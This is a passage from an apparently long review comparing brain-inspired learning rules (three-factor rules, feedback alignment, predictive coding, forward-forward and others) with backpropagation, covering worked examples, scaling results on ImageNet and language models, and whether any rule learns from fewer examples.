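The shortest trace has almost completely decayed by the time the milk comes, while the longest gives the two misses nearly as much credit as the grasp that worked. The one-second trace gives most of the credit to the right synapses, but the second miss still gets over a third as much as the success, and only repetition can correct this. Once the baby expects the milk, M falls to zero and the weights stop changing. If the bottle is then empty, M is negative and the same traces weaken the synapses.

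Theorists had long argued that traces for learning simple actions should last between about 0.2 and 2 seconds. Experimenters did not measure them until the mid-2010s, and Gerstner and colleagues review the results. In the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions, dopamine strengthened synapses if it arrived during the joint activity or up to a second later, but not four seconds later. In the cortex, noradrenaline could strengthen synapses after five seconds but not ten, and serotonin could weaken them after 2.5 seconds but not five. In the hippocampus, dopamine still had an effect after about a minute, but this may have more to do with stabilising memories than with learning from rewards.

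These experiments are good evidence that synapses keep traces for roughly the right length of time. They are weaker evidence about ordinary learning because the experimenters triggered the joint activity and supplied the chemicals themselves.

### A lasting change in a single lap

A striking example of fast learning at a synapse comes from the hippocampus. Its place cells fire when an animal is in a particular spot, known as the cell's place field. Behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity (BTSP) can give a silent cell a place field in one trial.

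*Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* (Milstein, Li and colleagues, 2021) examines how BTSP changes cells that already have a place field. The researchers recorded from mice running on a 185-centimetre circular treadmill. On a few consecutive laps, they injected a 0.3-second pulse of current into a cell when the mouse reached a chosen spot. The pulse caused a plateau potential, a long surge of voltage in the cell's branches. In most cells, the place field then moved towards the chosen spot and ended up about 20 centimetres from it on average.

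For this, a synapse needs both its own recent input, which carries information about where the mouse is, and a plateau potential. According to *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)*, the plateau potential normally depends on input from the entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring region. Inputs that were active within a few seconds of the plateau can change, so a mouse that runs faster gets a wider place field. Weak inputs strengthen and strong ones weaken, so an old field fades while a new one forms.

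BTSP resembles a three-factor rule, with the plateau acting as M, but unlike Hebb's rule it doesn't require the receiving cell to be active when the input arrives. Milstein and colleagues cite earlier work in which synapses strengthened even though the receiving cell didn't spike, or show any measurable voltage change at its body, at that moment. In their own experiments, artificially raising or lowering the cell's voltage didn't determine whether synapses strengthened or weakened. *A generalized mathematical framework for the calcium control hypothesis* (2025) notes that the chemistry remains unclear, though several models assume some form of eligibility trace.

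Place fields also appear suddenly without injected current. *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* reports that silent cells in mice abruptly acquired fields after 23 laps on average, and that they had been active at that location on only about one earlier lap.

BTSP is sample-efficient in the sense that it can store a link between a cell and a place in one trial. A signal from outside the synapse determines which cell learns and when, and *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)* treats the timing of that signal as roughly random. Such a signal may be enough for memorising a route, but it doesn't identify which of a network's millions of connections made it mistake a zebra for a horse.

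### Why one reward is a weak teacher

A reward signal carries information about mistakes, but every synapse gets the same number. A network small enough to work through by hand illustrates the drawback.

An input of 1 feeds two hidden units through weights of 0.5 and −0.3. The units are linear, so their activities are also 0.5 and −0.3. Their output weights are 0.8 and −0.4, so the output is 0.8 × 0.5 + (−0.4) × (−0.3) = 0.52. The target is 1, so the error is 0.48, and the loss, half the squared error, is 0.1152. Backpropagation multiplies the error by each output weight, so it raises the weight into the first hidden unit in proportion to 0.384 and lowers the weight into the second in proportion to 0.192.

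Hidden units that receive only a reward, equal to the fall in the loss, can still learn by trial and error, using a method called node perturbation. Each unit adds a little random noise to its activity. The weights then move in the direction of the noise if the loss falls and in the opposite direction if it rises. *Towards Biologically Plausible Computing* (2024) gives the update as Δw = −(η/σ²)(L′ − L)ξx, where ξ is the noise, σ is its typical size, x is the input, and L′ and L are the losses with and without noise. This is a three-factor rule in which ξx is the trace and the fall in the loss is M.

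If the noise in each unit is either +0.1 or −0.1, there are four equally likely trials:

| Noise in the two units | Output | Fall in loss | Change to the hidden weights (before step size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1, +0.1 | 0.56 | 0.0184 | (0.184, 0.184) |
| +0.1, −0.1 | 0.64 | 0.0504 | (0.504, −0.504) |
| −0.1, +0.1 | 0.40 | −0.0648 | (0.648, −0.648) |
| −0.1, −0.1 | 0.48 | −0.0200 | (0.200, 0.200) |
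| Average | | | (0.384, −0.192) |

Averaged over trials, the update is exactly the one backpropagation computes, but half of the trials move the second weight in the wrong direction. When both units go up, the first lowers the loss more than the second raises it, so the rule credits both.

More units make this worse, because each unit's estimate includes the effects of all the others. For small, independent noise of this kind in n units, the expected squared error of the estimate is n − 1 times the squared size of the true gradient. Averaging over T trials divides this error by T. A network with 1,001 noisy units would need 1,000 trials to reduce the error to the squared size of the gradient, while backpropagation computes the gradient for the same example in a single backward pass.

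Learning speed scales in the same way. In *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, Werfel, Xie and Seung analysed a single linear layer. At the best step size, node perturbation, which adds noise to the units, was slower than gradient descent by a factor equal to the number of outputs. Adding noise to the weights instead was slower by a further factor equal to the number of inputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 100 outputs, node perturbation would be 100 times slower than gradient descent, and adding noise to the weights would be 100,000 times slower.

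Besides size, the length of each trial and the task's effective dimensionality also matter. *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (2026) cites an analysis in which, depending on these two factors, adding noise to the weights worked as well as adding it to the units, or better. Making the units' activities less correlated also helps, and *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) takes this approach. Still, that paper cites a 2022 finding that ordinary node perturbation takes 100 to 1,000 times as many training cycles as backpropagation, which would be a data gain k of 0.01 or less.

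So if the brain learns quickly, it probably doesn't do so by sending one reward signal to a huge number of synapses and waiting for the noise to average out. It may not need to rely on a single signal. *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons* (Bellec, Scherr and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that dopamine signals differ between groups of neurons, and the brain has other feedback pathways that could carry more detailed error signals.

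### Sending errors through random connections

Feedback alignment, the method that Lillicrap and colleagues tested, keeps backpropagation's equation but replaces Wᵀ with a table of fixed random weights, B:

δ_l = (B_{l+1} δ_{l+1}) ⊙ φ′(a_l)

If the random feedback weights in the small network are 0.6 and 0.3, multiplying them by the error of 0.48 gives (0.288, 0.144), compared with backpropagation's (0.384, −0.192). The second weight initially moves in the wrong direction, but the step still helps because the first weight moves in the right direction and has more influence on the output. With a step size of 0.1 and the output weights held fixed, feedback alignment raises the output from 0.52 to 0.537, while backpropagation raises it to 0.558.

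The first step improved the output partly by luck. Feedback weights of −0.6 and 0.3 would have made it worse. The rule works more generally because the forward weights adapt to the feedback. The errors sent back through the random weights push the hidden units towards activity that resembles those weights. The output weights change in proportion to that activity, so they also drift towards the feedback weights, and the errors sent back become more accurate.

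Training on one example gives this process little time to act. If the small network trains on the example repeatedly, in tiny steps, until its error disappears, the output weights end at about (1.14, −0.52). Their similarity to the feedback weights rises only from 0.60 to 0.63, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Training on many varied examples gives the weights more time to align.

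Even then, alignment can stall in deeper networks. In *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment*, Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath (2026) trained a network with four convolutional layers, and only the upper layers aligned with their feedback. Successive updates had become very similar. On a measure of their variety that goes up to 100, feedback alignment ended at 12, while backpropagation came close to 100. Using an optimiser that spreads each update more evenly across directions improved alignment, which supports the researchers' explanation that the updates were too repetitive.

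Other methods train the feedback weights instead of leaving them random. In Kolen–Pollack learning, for example, each forward weight and its matching feedback weight receive the same changes and both slowly decay, so the initial difference between them fades.

Direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to every hidden layer, through a separate random table for each layer. This removes backward locking, because no layer has to wait for the one above it. With a single hidden layer, as in the small network, the two kinds of feedback alignment are identical.

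E-prop combines this sort of feedback with eligibility traces, for networks of spiking neurons that contain loops. In such a network, a spike can affect an output much later. The standard method, backpropagation through time, stores the whole history of activity and then works backwards through it as though each moment were another layer. Bellec and colleagues proved that the gradient for a connection from neuron i to neuron j can also be written as

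dE/dW_ji = Σ_t L_j(t) · e_ji(t)

where E is the loss. The trace e_ji(t) records how the connection has influenced neuron j's spiking, and a synapse can keep it up to date as events happen. The learning signal L_j(t) is how much the loss depends on neuron j's spike at time t.

This equation is exact, but the true L_j(t) depends on future errors. E-prop replaces it with the current output errors, sent to each neuron through its own feedback weights. These weights can match the forward weights, stay fixed at random values, or be learned. The approximation accounts for effects that persist inside a neuron but ignores any effect it has through the later firing of other neurons.

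Bellec and colleagues tested this on a simulated version of a task for rodents. The network receives cues on the left and right, and later has to turn to the side that had more. The cues come in the first 1.05 seconds of a 2.25-second trial, and errors arrive only in the last 0.15 seconds. E-prop learned the task, somewhat more slowly than backpropagation through time. It needed neurons that become harder to excite after they fire and recover slowly, which carries a memory of the cues across the gap. Backpropagation through time also failed without such neurons, so having them mattered more than the choice between the two rules.

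### Settling before learning

In predictive coding, the network changes its activities before it changes its weights. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the energy F adds up the squared prediction errors:

F = ½ Σ ‖x_l − f(W_l x_{l−1})‖²

Here x_l is the activity of layer l, and f is the activation function. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (Innocenti, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The trainer fixes the first layer to the input and the last layer to the correct answer, and a forward pass sets the starting activities of the layers in between. Those activities then change in small steps that lower F until they settle. Each weight changes only after that, in proportion to the sending unit's activity times the receiving unit's prediction error.

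In the small network, the hidden activities start at 0.5 and −0.3, and the whole error of 0.48 is at the output. The activities then settle at about 0.713 and −0.407. This reduces the output error to 0.267 and gives the hidden units errors of 0.213 and −0.107, because their activities have moved away from what the input predicts. The hidden weights change in proportion to these hidden errors, so their update is backpropagation's update divided by 1.8.

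The two rules change the output weights in slightly different directions. Backpropagation would change them in proportion to (0.240, −0.144), and predictive coding changes them in proportion to (0.190, −0.108). Innocenti proves that in networks without activation curves, the settled energy equals the usual squared error divided by a factor that depends on the weights. Here that factor is 1.8, which is 1 plus the squares of the two output weights. Because learning changes this factor as well as the error, the weights can follow different paths under the two rules.

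The local rule's weight updates match backpropagation's when the output pulls only weakly on the hidden activities, which then hardly move. Much of the early theory looked for conditions like this to show that a brain could approximate backpropagation. The cases where the two differ are more relevant to finding a better rule. Innocenti finds that letting the hidden activities settle makes the weight updates behave as if they took the curvature of the loss into account, although each synapse uses only local signals. In theory, this should help networks escape flat regions where backpropagation slows down.

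Settling takes far more compute than backpropagation on ordinary chips. Each step recomputes the predictions and sends errors back, which takes about 4 FLOP per weight. Twenty steps, plus the forward pass and the weight update, take about 84 FLOP per weight, compared with 6 for backpropagation, so the multiplier c is about 14. Deep networks may need many more steps, because the error starts at the output and travels only one layer per step. The plain version also sends errors back through the same weights that carried the predictions forward, so it doesn't by itself solve the weight transport problem.

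Equilibrium propagation also lets the network settle, but it does so twice and compares the results. Its units have two-way connections. In the free phase, the network receives the input and settles into a state of low energy. In the nudged phase, a weak force pulls the output towards the target, and the network settles again. The change to a weight is

Δw_ij ∝ (1/β) · (s_i s_j in the nudged phase − s_i s_j in the free phase)

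where s_i and s_j are the activities of the two units, and β is the strength of the nudge. Suppose two units have activities of 0.5 and 0.4 in the free phase, and a nudge of 0.1 moves them to 0.51 and 0.42. Their product rises from 0.200 to 0.214, so the connection strengthens in proportion to 0.0142/0.1, or 0.142. No separate error signal travels backwards, because the difference between the phases contains the error. Al Mubasher and Awad explain that the update becomes an exact gradient as the nudge shrinks to zero, and that nudging in both directions reduces the bias from a finite nudge. The synapse, however, has to remember one phase while the network goes through the other.

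Target propagation, a related method, gives each layer a target activity instead of an error. It calculates these targets by passing the desired output backwards through learned, approximate inverses of the layers above.

### Giving every layer its own goal

Another approach gives each layer its own loss, so errors don't travel between layers and each layer can learn without waiting for the layers above it.

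Geoffrey Hinton's forward-forward algorithm trains each layer to distinguish real data from fake. The fake examples might be blends of two pictures, or pictures with the wrong label attached. Each layer adjusts its weights to raise its activity, the sum of its units' squared outputs, on real examples and lower it on fake ones. It then rescales its output to a standard size, because otherwise the next layer could separate real from fake by the overall level of activity and would learn nothing new. Each synapse makes a Hebbian change for real data and the reverse for fake data, so the algorithm needs to broadcast only whether the example is real.

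CLAPP, short for contrastive local and predictive plasticity, needs no labels. As *Can Local Learning Match Self-Supervised Backpropagation?* (Wu, Delrocq and colleagues, 2026) describes it, every layer receives two altered copies of one picture, and connections within the layer predict its response to one copy from its response to the other. The layer's response to a different picture should not fit the prediction. Synapses don't change when the matching score is above 1 for the two copies or below −1 for the different picture. To update, a synapse needs the activity of the two cells it connects, the prediction from within the layer, and a broadcast signal for "same picture" or "different picture".

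A layer trained only on its own objective could discard information that later layers need. Wu and colleagues found that this doesn't happen with CLAPP if the network has no nonlinear activation functions and its layers rotate patterns of activity without stretching them. CLAPP's local updates are then identical to those from backpropagating the last layer's loss, which they confirmed in a six-layer network with 128 units per layer. The match got worse with ordinary random weights or nonlinear activation functions, especially in the early layers. When each layer is narrower than the one before, using the top layer's activity as the reference for every layer brings the updates closer to backpropagation's again.

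Both methods change the training objective as well as the learning rule, so a fair test compares them with backpropagation on the same kind of objective, as Wu and colleagues do.

### Which rules follow the gradient?

| Rule | What reaches the synapse, besides the two cells' activity | Relation to the gradient of the task's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian, Oja's, spike timing | Nothing | None |
| BTSP | A plateau potential in the receiving cell | None |
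| Reward-based three-factor rules, node perturbation | One broadcast number | Can match it on average, with a lot of noise |
| Feedback alignment, direct feedback alignment | An error sent through random weights | Rough approximation that improves as the weights align |
| E-prop | Current output errors, weighted separately for each neuron | Approximation that leaves out later effects through other neurons |
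| Predictive coding | A local prediction error, after settling | Approximates it when activities barely move, and departs from it otherwise |
| Equilibrium propagation | The change in activity between two phases | Exact as the nudge shrinks to zero |
| Forward-forward, CLAPP | "Real or fake", or a prediction plus "same or different" | Follow each layer's own loss, which agrees with the whole network's only in special cases |

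How to classify three-factor rules is debatable because it depends on what M and e contain. Al Mubasher and Awad count them as rules that don't use the gradient and can't assign credit in deep networks, which is right for many of them. But Gerstner and colleagues point out that some can be derived directly by following the gradient of expected reward.

There is little reason to expect a large data gain from most rules that approximate the gradient. Wu and colleagues observe that such rules generally perform better the closer they get to backpropagation's gradient. If feedback alignment matched that gradient exactly, it would be backpropagation with more biologically plausible wiring, and its k would be about 1. A rule with a much higher k would have to depart from the gradient in a way that helps. Among the rules that can train a deep network on a task, predictive coding has the best-developed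 theory of why its departures might help.

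## How do these rules perform as networks and datasets grow?

Most brain-inspired rules do well on small problems. Researchers usually use three image datasets to test how far the rules scale. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains tiny colour photographs of ten kinds of object, and ImageNet contains over a million photographs of 1,000 kinds of object.

*Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, 2018) was the first study to try such rules on ImageNet. It used networks in which each unit takes input from only a small patch of the image, and tested feedback alignment, which sends errors back through random weights, and target propagation, which sends back target activities. On MNIST, feedback alignment misclassified 1.26% of test images and backpropagation 1.17%. The gap grew to 5 percentage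 points on CIFAR-10 (37.4% against 32.4%) and to 22 on ImageNet (93.1% against 71.4%). Target propagation did worse still on ImageNet, with errors of 98% to 99%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing.

### The record by family

Al Mubasher and Awad searched the literature up to June 2026 and listed the strongest result for each family of rules. Two of their entries need correcting. They found no full ImageNet result for predictive coding or equilibrium propagation, but *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) reports one for a method that combines the two. They also give forward-forward an ImageNet accuracy of 26.2%, but *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding* (Gong, Staszewski and Xu, 2025) reports 51.6% for the same method. The table uses these two papers' figures. Its ResNet-50 figures for the feedback alignment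 family come from *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (Akrout, Wilson and colleagues, 2019). The table shows test error, so lower is better.

| Rule | Largest test | Result | Backpropagation baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target propagation | ImageNet, locally connected network | 98.3% | 71.4% |
| Feedback alignment | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 98.9% | 22.9% |
| Sign-symmetry | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 33.8% | 22.9% |
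| Kolen–Pollack | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 22.9% |
| Weight Mirror | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 23.4% | 22.9% |
| Product feedback alignment | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 30.7% | 30.3% |
| Predictive coding with equilibrium propagation | ImageNet, 10-layer network | 13.2% (five guesses allowed) | 12.2% (five guesses allowed) |
| Forward-forward | ImageNet | 48.4% | 23.8% (ResNet-50, a different network) |
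| Dendritic localized learning | CIFAR and small subsets of ImageNet | Competitive | Same kinds of network |
| E-prop | Speech sounds, two Atari games | Worse than the baseline | Backpropagation through time |
| Spike timing (STDP) | MNIST | 5% | About 1.5% (a different network) |

On ResNet-50, plain feedback alignment barely beats guessing, while weight mirrors and Kolen–Pollack learning, two variants that also learn their feedback weights, come within a percentage point of backpropagation's accuracy. To find out why, Akrout and colleagues measured the angle between the error signal reaching each layer and the one backpropagation would have sent, where 0 degrees is a perfect match and 90 degrees means the two are unrelated. With feedback alignment, the angle stayed above 80 degrees in most layers. A weight mirror, in which neurons sometimes fire at random so that the feedback synapses can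 learn the forward weights, kept it below 25 degrees. Kolen–Pollack learning brought it close to zero. *Feedback alignment in deep convolutional networks* (Moskovitz, Litwin-Kumar and Abbott, 2018) had already suggested that aligning the forward and feedback weights is critical in deep networks.

Sign-symmetry is an intermediate case that copies only the sign of each forward weight. *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018) tested it on ImageNet with ResNet-18 and the older AlexNet. Al Mubasher and Awad describe sign-symmetry as within a few percent of backpropagation, which is generous, since it was 9 points behind on ResNet-18 and 11 behind on ResNet-50 in tests by Akrout and colleagues. Changing the order of two operations in the network recovered only about a point.

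Even the best of these results may not carry over to other networks. *Two Routes to Scalable Credit Assignment without Weight Symmetry* (2020) found that Kolen–Pollack learning matched backpropagation on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 but fell behind on a revised ResNet-50 and on versions with 101 and 152 layers. *Deep Learning without Weight Symmetry* introduced product feedback alignment, which uses an extra population of neurons and two sets of feedback weights whose product comes to match the forward weights. The best version of this rule is within 0.4 points of backpropagation on ResNet-18, but Al Mubasher and Awad found no test on a larger network.

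### Predictive coding reaches ImageNet

The largest predictive coding networks that Al Mubasher and Awad found had about 15 layers and approached backpropagation's performance on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Innocenti kept networks of more than 100 layers stable during training, but only on simple classification tasks.

Another obstacle has been the amount of compute required. One variant of predictive coding reproduces backpropagation's gradient and matches its accuracy on CIFAR-10, but takes about 100 times as much compute. In the terms used earlier, its data gain k is about 1 and its compute multiplier c is about 100. Predictive coding's overhead can be reduced. Kerjan and colleagues cite a 2025 method that lets a network's errors settle instead of its activities, which solves an equivalent problem and makes simulations more than 100 times faster. The overhead and the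 speedup were measured in different experiments, so we can't assume they cancel out.

Kerjan and colleagues reached full-size ImageNet by changing how the network learns about its mistakes. They nudged its output in both directions, as in equilibrium propagation, instead of moving it directly towards the correct answer, as is more common in predictive coding. The two methods performed about equally well on CIFAR-100, but nudging was clearly better on a shrunken version of ImageNet with the same 1,000 categories.

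That difference matters for whether predictive coding could beat backpropagation, because predictive coding's theoretical advantages come from departing from backpropagation's gradient. The more common method generally does depart from it, but the version that scaled best uses weak nudging, which is designed to approximate that gradient. The ImageNet result is therefore good evidence that a predictive coding network can learn a hard task, but very little evidence that it would need less data than backpropagation.

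### What happens when no error travels back?

Al Mubasher and Awad call a rule strictly local if it sends no error signal back through the network, even through random weights. Hebbian and spike-timing rules qualify, as does forward-forward, which gives each layer its own goal. Every rule that comes within about a point of backpropagation on ImageNet still sends an error signal back.

Forward-forward has the best strictly local result in the table, at 48.4%. Gong and colleagues gave each layer the correct label and had that layer classify the image through a fixed table of random weights. Earlier methods of this kind needed more feature channels in every layer as the number of categories grew, which made 1,000 categories impractical. Removing that requirement was progress, but the result is still about 25 points below that of a standard ResNet-50.

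Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, offer two explanations for why forward-forward falls further behind as networks get deeper. One is that every layer is learning from a moving target. All the layers change at once, so an update to layer 3 changes the inputs that layer 4 is trying to learn from. They prove a bound of the form

V_t ≤ (1 − ημ/2)^t · V_0 + F

where V_t is how far the layers' losses are above their minimum after t steps, on average, η is the step size, and μ measures how steep the loss is away from its minimum. The first term shrinks to zero with training, but F doesn't. F comes from the layers disturbing one another, and it grows exponentially with how strongly a network can amplify small changes in its inputs. The bound only allows for such a floor and doesn't prove that one exists. In a small simulation, however, the losses fell quickly for about 1,000 steps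 and then levelled off at a height that depended on the number of layers.

The other explanation is that layers come to respond to different inputs in similar ways. Suppose an early layer responds to zebras and horses in almost the same way. Because the two have different correct answers, backpropagation sends different errors back to that layer, which push its responses apart. A forward-forward layer never receives those errors, and once the distinction is lost, later layers can't recover it.

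Wu, Liu and Chen measure the variety in a layer's error signals by their effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions they cover. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the strengths of those directions, then

effective rank = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Four directions with equal strengths of 1 give an effective rank of 16/4 = 4. Strengths of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give 144/84, or about 1.7, because one direction dominates. To compare whole networks, the paper subtracts 1 from each layer's effective rank and adds up the results. Under the paper's assumptions, this total grows at least in proportion to depth with backpropagation, but has a fixed upper limit with forward-forward. For example, if the first layer contributed 0.5 and each later layer contributed half as much as the one before, the total would never exceed 1, however many layers the network had.

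These theorems don't show that local learning must fail. The proof that inputs become alike assumes that the weights are random and independent of one another, as they are before training. The proof for backpropagation assumes that errors pass back through almost the same transformation for every input. The experiments are more convincing. One used a 12-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with forward-forward's objective, but with the layers divided into blocks and errors traveling freely within each block.

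| How far errors could travel | Accuracy | Average effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Within each layer (12 blocks) | 53.0% | 2.2 |
| Within 2 layers (6 blocks) | 58.1% | 5.1 |
| Within 3 layers (4 blocks) | 67.6% | 4.9 |
| Within 4 layers (3 blocks) | 72.2% | 5.1 |
| Within 6 layers (2 blocks) | 76.2% | 7.6 |
| Through all 12 layers (1 block) | 78.7% | 8.0 |
| Ordinary backpropagation | 85.7% | 31.7 |

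The single-block network uses forward-forward's objective but backpropagation's credit assignment. Stopping errors from passing between blocks therefore seems to account for about 26 of the 33 points between strictly local training and ordinary backpropagation, and the objective for the other 7. Lack of variety in the error signals probably explains only part of the 26-point loss, because accuracy rose by 14 points between the six-block and three-block networks while effective rank hardly changed. In another experiment, spreading each update evenly across its possible directions raised forward-forward's accuracy from 47% to 58%, still 21 points below backpropagation.

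### Tests on language models

Image networks are small by current standards, and the forecasts mostly concern language models. In *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation*, Filipovich, Cappelli and colleagues (2022) tested direct feedback alignment, which sends the output error directly to every layer through random weights. They trained transformers with 57 million to 509 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of English web text. For each rule, they plotted the lowest loss reached with each amount of compute, C, and fitted a curve in which loss is proportional to C^α.

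For backpropagation, α was −0.071, so ten times as much compute cut the loss by about 15%. For direct feedback alignment, α was −0.040, a cut of about 9%. When only the top layer learned, α was −0.019, a cut of about 4%. The deeper layers were therefore learning something from the random feedback, but direct feedback alignment fell further behind backpropagation as compute grew.

Filipovich and colleagues made several choices that favoured direct feedback alignment. They tuned its settings separately and used backpropagation within each transformer block because this improved the results. Despite using some backpropagation, they counted only 4 FLOP per weight per token, as if sending errors back took no compute, compared with 6 for full backpropagation. Even when they counted only 2, as if special hardware eliminated the compute for weight updates too, direct feedback alignment was not the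 better choice at any compute budget. Their result covers one rule and one kind of model, and they note that new techniques might help.

Strictly local rules also do badly on language. Wu, Liu and Chen trained transformers with 7 million to 124 million parameters, increasing the data in proportion, and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among. Forward-forward's perplexity was 3.7 times backpropagation's in the smallest model (516 against 138) and 9.2 times in the largest (258 against 28). A local method in which every layer makes its own prediction of the next token did much better, but its perplexity also grew relative to backpropagation's, from 1.2 times to 1.5 times.

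As a compromise, two recent studies split a transformer into two or four blocks. Backpropagation runs inside each block, but error signals don't pass between blocks, and each block has to predict upcoming tokens by itself. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (Moon, Zaheer et al., 2026) tested several versions with 125 million and 400 million parameters. At 400 million, splitting the network into two blocks raised the best version's loss by 0.027 compared with ordinary backpropagation, and splitting it into four raised it by 0.062. When every block predicted only the next token, the first block did nearly as well as the whole network. Each block had learned to make its own predictions and did little to prepare useful features for the next one.

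The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that training a 400-million-parameter model on 27% less data would raise its loss by about 0.062, roughly the gap between four-block training and backpropagation. The data gain k of four-block training is therefore about 0.73. The extra parts that make each block's predictions raise compute per token by 48%, so c is about 1.5. Matching backpropagation would then take about twice as much total compute. This estimate is rough because the formula comes from models trained on different text.

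*SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest result of this kind, with models of up to 2 billion parameters trained on 15 billion tokens. Each block makes its predictions through a copy of the final block's output weights from the previous training step, so it gets some information about what the final block has learned but no errors from the current example.

| Model with 2 billion parameters | Perplexity | Average score on six tasks |
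|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 20.9 | 46.1% |
| Two blocks | 21.6 | 45.8% |
| Four blocks | 22.2 | 45.3% |

With four blocks, the gap in perplexity narrowed from 11% at 340 million parameters to 6% at 2 billion. Wu, Liu and Chen found a widening gap, but in their strictly local networks, every added layer is another place where error signals stop. Yin and colleagues kept the number of blocks fixed as their models grew. They didn't use eight blocks because that would have increased compute per token by 89% in their smallest model.

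SOLO mainly saves memory and speeds up training. A block can update without waiting for errors from later blocks, so each chip has less to store. A model spread across several chips trained up to 1.44 times as fast with SOLO as with backpropagation. That could make training cheaper, but SOLO didn't need less data than backpropagation.

### Do hardware and tuning explain the gap?

Backpropagation has had decades of engineering and runs on GPUs, the standard AI chips, which are better suited to its dense arithmetic than to sparse, local updates. Al Mubasher and Awad connect this to the "hardware lottery", Sara Hooker's term for how an idea's success depends on the available hardware as well as its merits.

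Other chips can do much better with sparse signals. Intel's Loihi, which computes with spikes and keeps memory next to its processing units, beat conventional processors by a factor of more than 1,000 on a combined measure of energy and delay. However, the task was finding a sparse description of data, not training a deep network. Engineers still usually train large spiking networks on GPUs with an approximate form of backpropagation, then move them to chips like Loihi.

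Hardware can explain why a local rule is slow or expensive to run, but it is a poor explanation for low accuracy. A faster chip doesn't change how many mistakes a network makes after a given number of training examples, and most of the comparisons above give both rules the same examples. Hardware more plausibly affects accuracy indirectly, by limiting what researchers can test and tune. Bartunov and colleagues couldn't run direct feedback alignment on ImageNet because its feedback weights didn't fit in a GPU's 16 gigabytes of memory. Slow simulations also leave researchers less time for tuning.

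The better objection is that engineers developed today's network designs, starting weights and optimisers for backpropagation. For this reason, Bartunov and colleagues thought it was too early to rule out target propagation. Forward-forward's recent progress on ImageNet suggests that more work on a rule can help a good deal. But weight mirrors came within half a point of backpropagation on ResNet-50, so a network designed for backpropagation isn't necessarily a handicap. Target propagation also failed on ImageNet even though Bartunov and colleagues chose their network designs to suit it.

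Tuning could easily account for a gap of a point or two, such as predictive coding's on ImageNet, and perhaps for a fair amount of forward-forward's, but it explains the whole pattern much less convincingly. In the block experiment on CIFAR-10, every forward-forward version used the same basic network and the same kind of chip, and accuracy rose each time errors could travel further. A strictly local rule might still work well in a very different kind of network that nobody has tried. Innocenti suggests that local rules may only become practical at scale on analog or brain-inspired chips, which would make such a network harder to find with today's equipment.

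### What would count as parity?

Al Mubasher and Awad say they would change their minds if a strictly local rule matched backpropagation's accuracy on full ImageNet or on a GPT-class language model, using comparable training compute. They had found no such result by June 2026, and the newer studies don't meet the test either. SOLO uses backpropagation inside its blocks. In the predictive coding network trained on ImageNet, errors still spread backwards from layer to layer as the network settles.

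The test is less demanding than it sounds. Its standard for ImageNet is a ResNet-50, a design from 2015, and "GPT-class" could mean anything from about 100 million parameters to more than a trillion. Passing the test would be important for neuroscience because it would show that a network can learn a hard task without sending errors back. But it could have little effect on AI forecasts, since a rule that only matches backpropagation on the same data has a k of 1.

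## Do any of them learn from fewer examples than backpropagation?

A rule that only equals backpropagation's accuracy on a full dataset could still do better with less data. Measuring sample efficiency means varying the number of training examples and finding how many each rule needs to reach the same accuracy. Most of the large tests so far used only one amount of training data.

### Would a copy of the gradient save any data?

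If a local rule changes every weight almost exactly as backpropagation would on each example, networks trained with the two rules will have nearly the same weights and make nearly the same mistakes after any number of examples. The local rule will therefore need about as many examples as backpropagation to learn a task.

In *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs* (2020), the local rule's updates stayed close to the true gradient throughout training. Its accuracy curves were almost indistinguishable from backpropagation's on CIFAR-10, the harder CIFAR-100, and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

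By this argument, a local rule can need less data than backpropagation only if it makes a different update, optimizes a different objective or starts from better assumptions about the task. Engineers can usually use a better objective or better assumptions with backpropagation too, so only a better update would be an advantage of the rule itself.

The argument assumes that small differences between updates stay small, but they could add up over many training steps. A large network has many settings of its weights that fit the training examples equally well, and some of them handle new examples better than others. An imperfect gradient could happen to lead to a better or a worse one. The argument also leaves out the possibility, which Zhang, Tang and Koyejo analysed, that a rule could estimate the average gradient from fewer examples.

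It's unclear from theory how much these gaps matter. *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks* (Millidge and Salvatori, 2022) proves that predictive coding converges to critical points of backpropagation's loss, where every slope is zero, even when its updates depart from the gradient. The two rules therefore have the same possible stopping points, but the proof doesn't establish which one each rule reaches or how many examples it needs.

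### A task with a known data requirement

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduces a task called the Random Hierarchy Model, which is useful here because theorists can predict how many examples backpropagation needs to learn it. Each class has m alternative "spellings", each a short string of high-level symbols. Each of those symbols has m spellings in lower-level symbols, and so on for L levels. The spellings are random but stay fixed throughout the task. The network receives only the bottom string and has to name the class.

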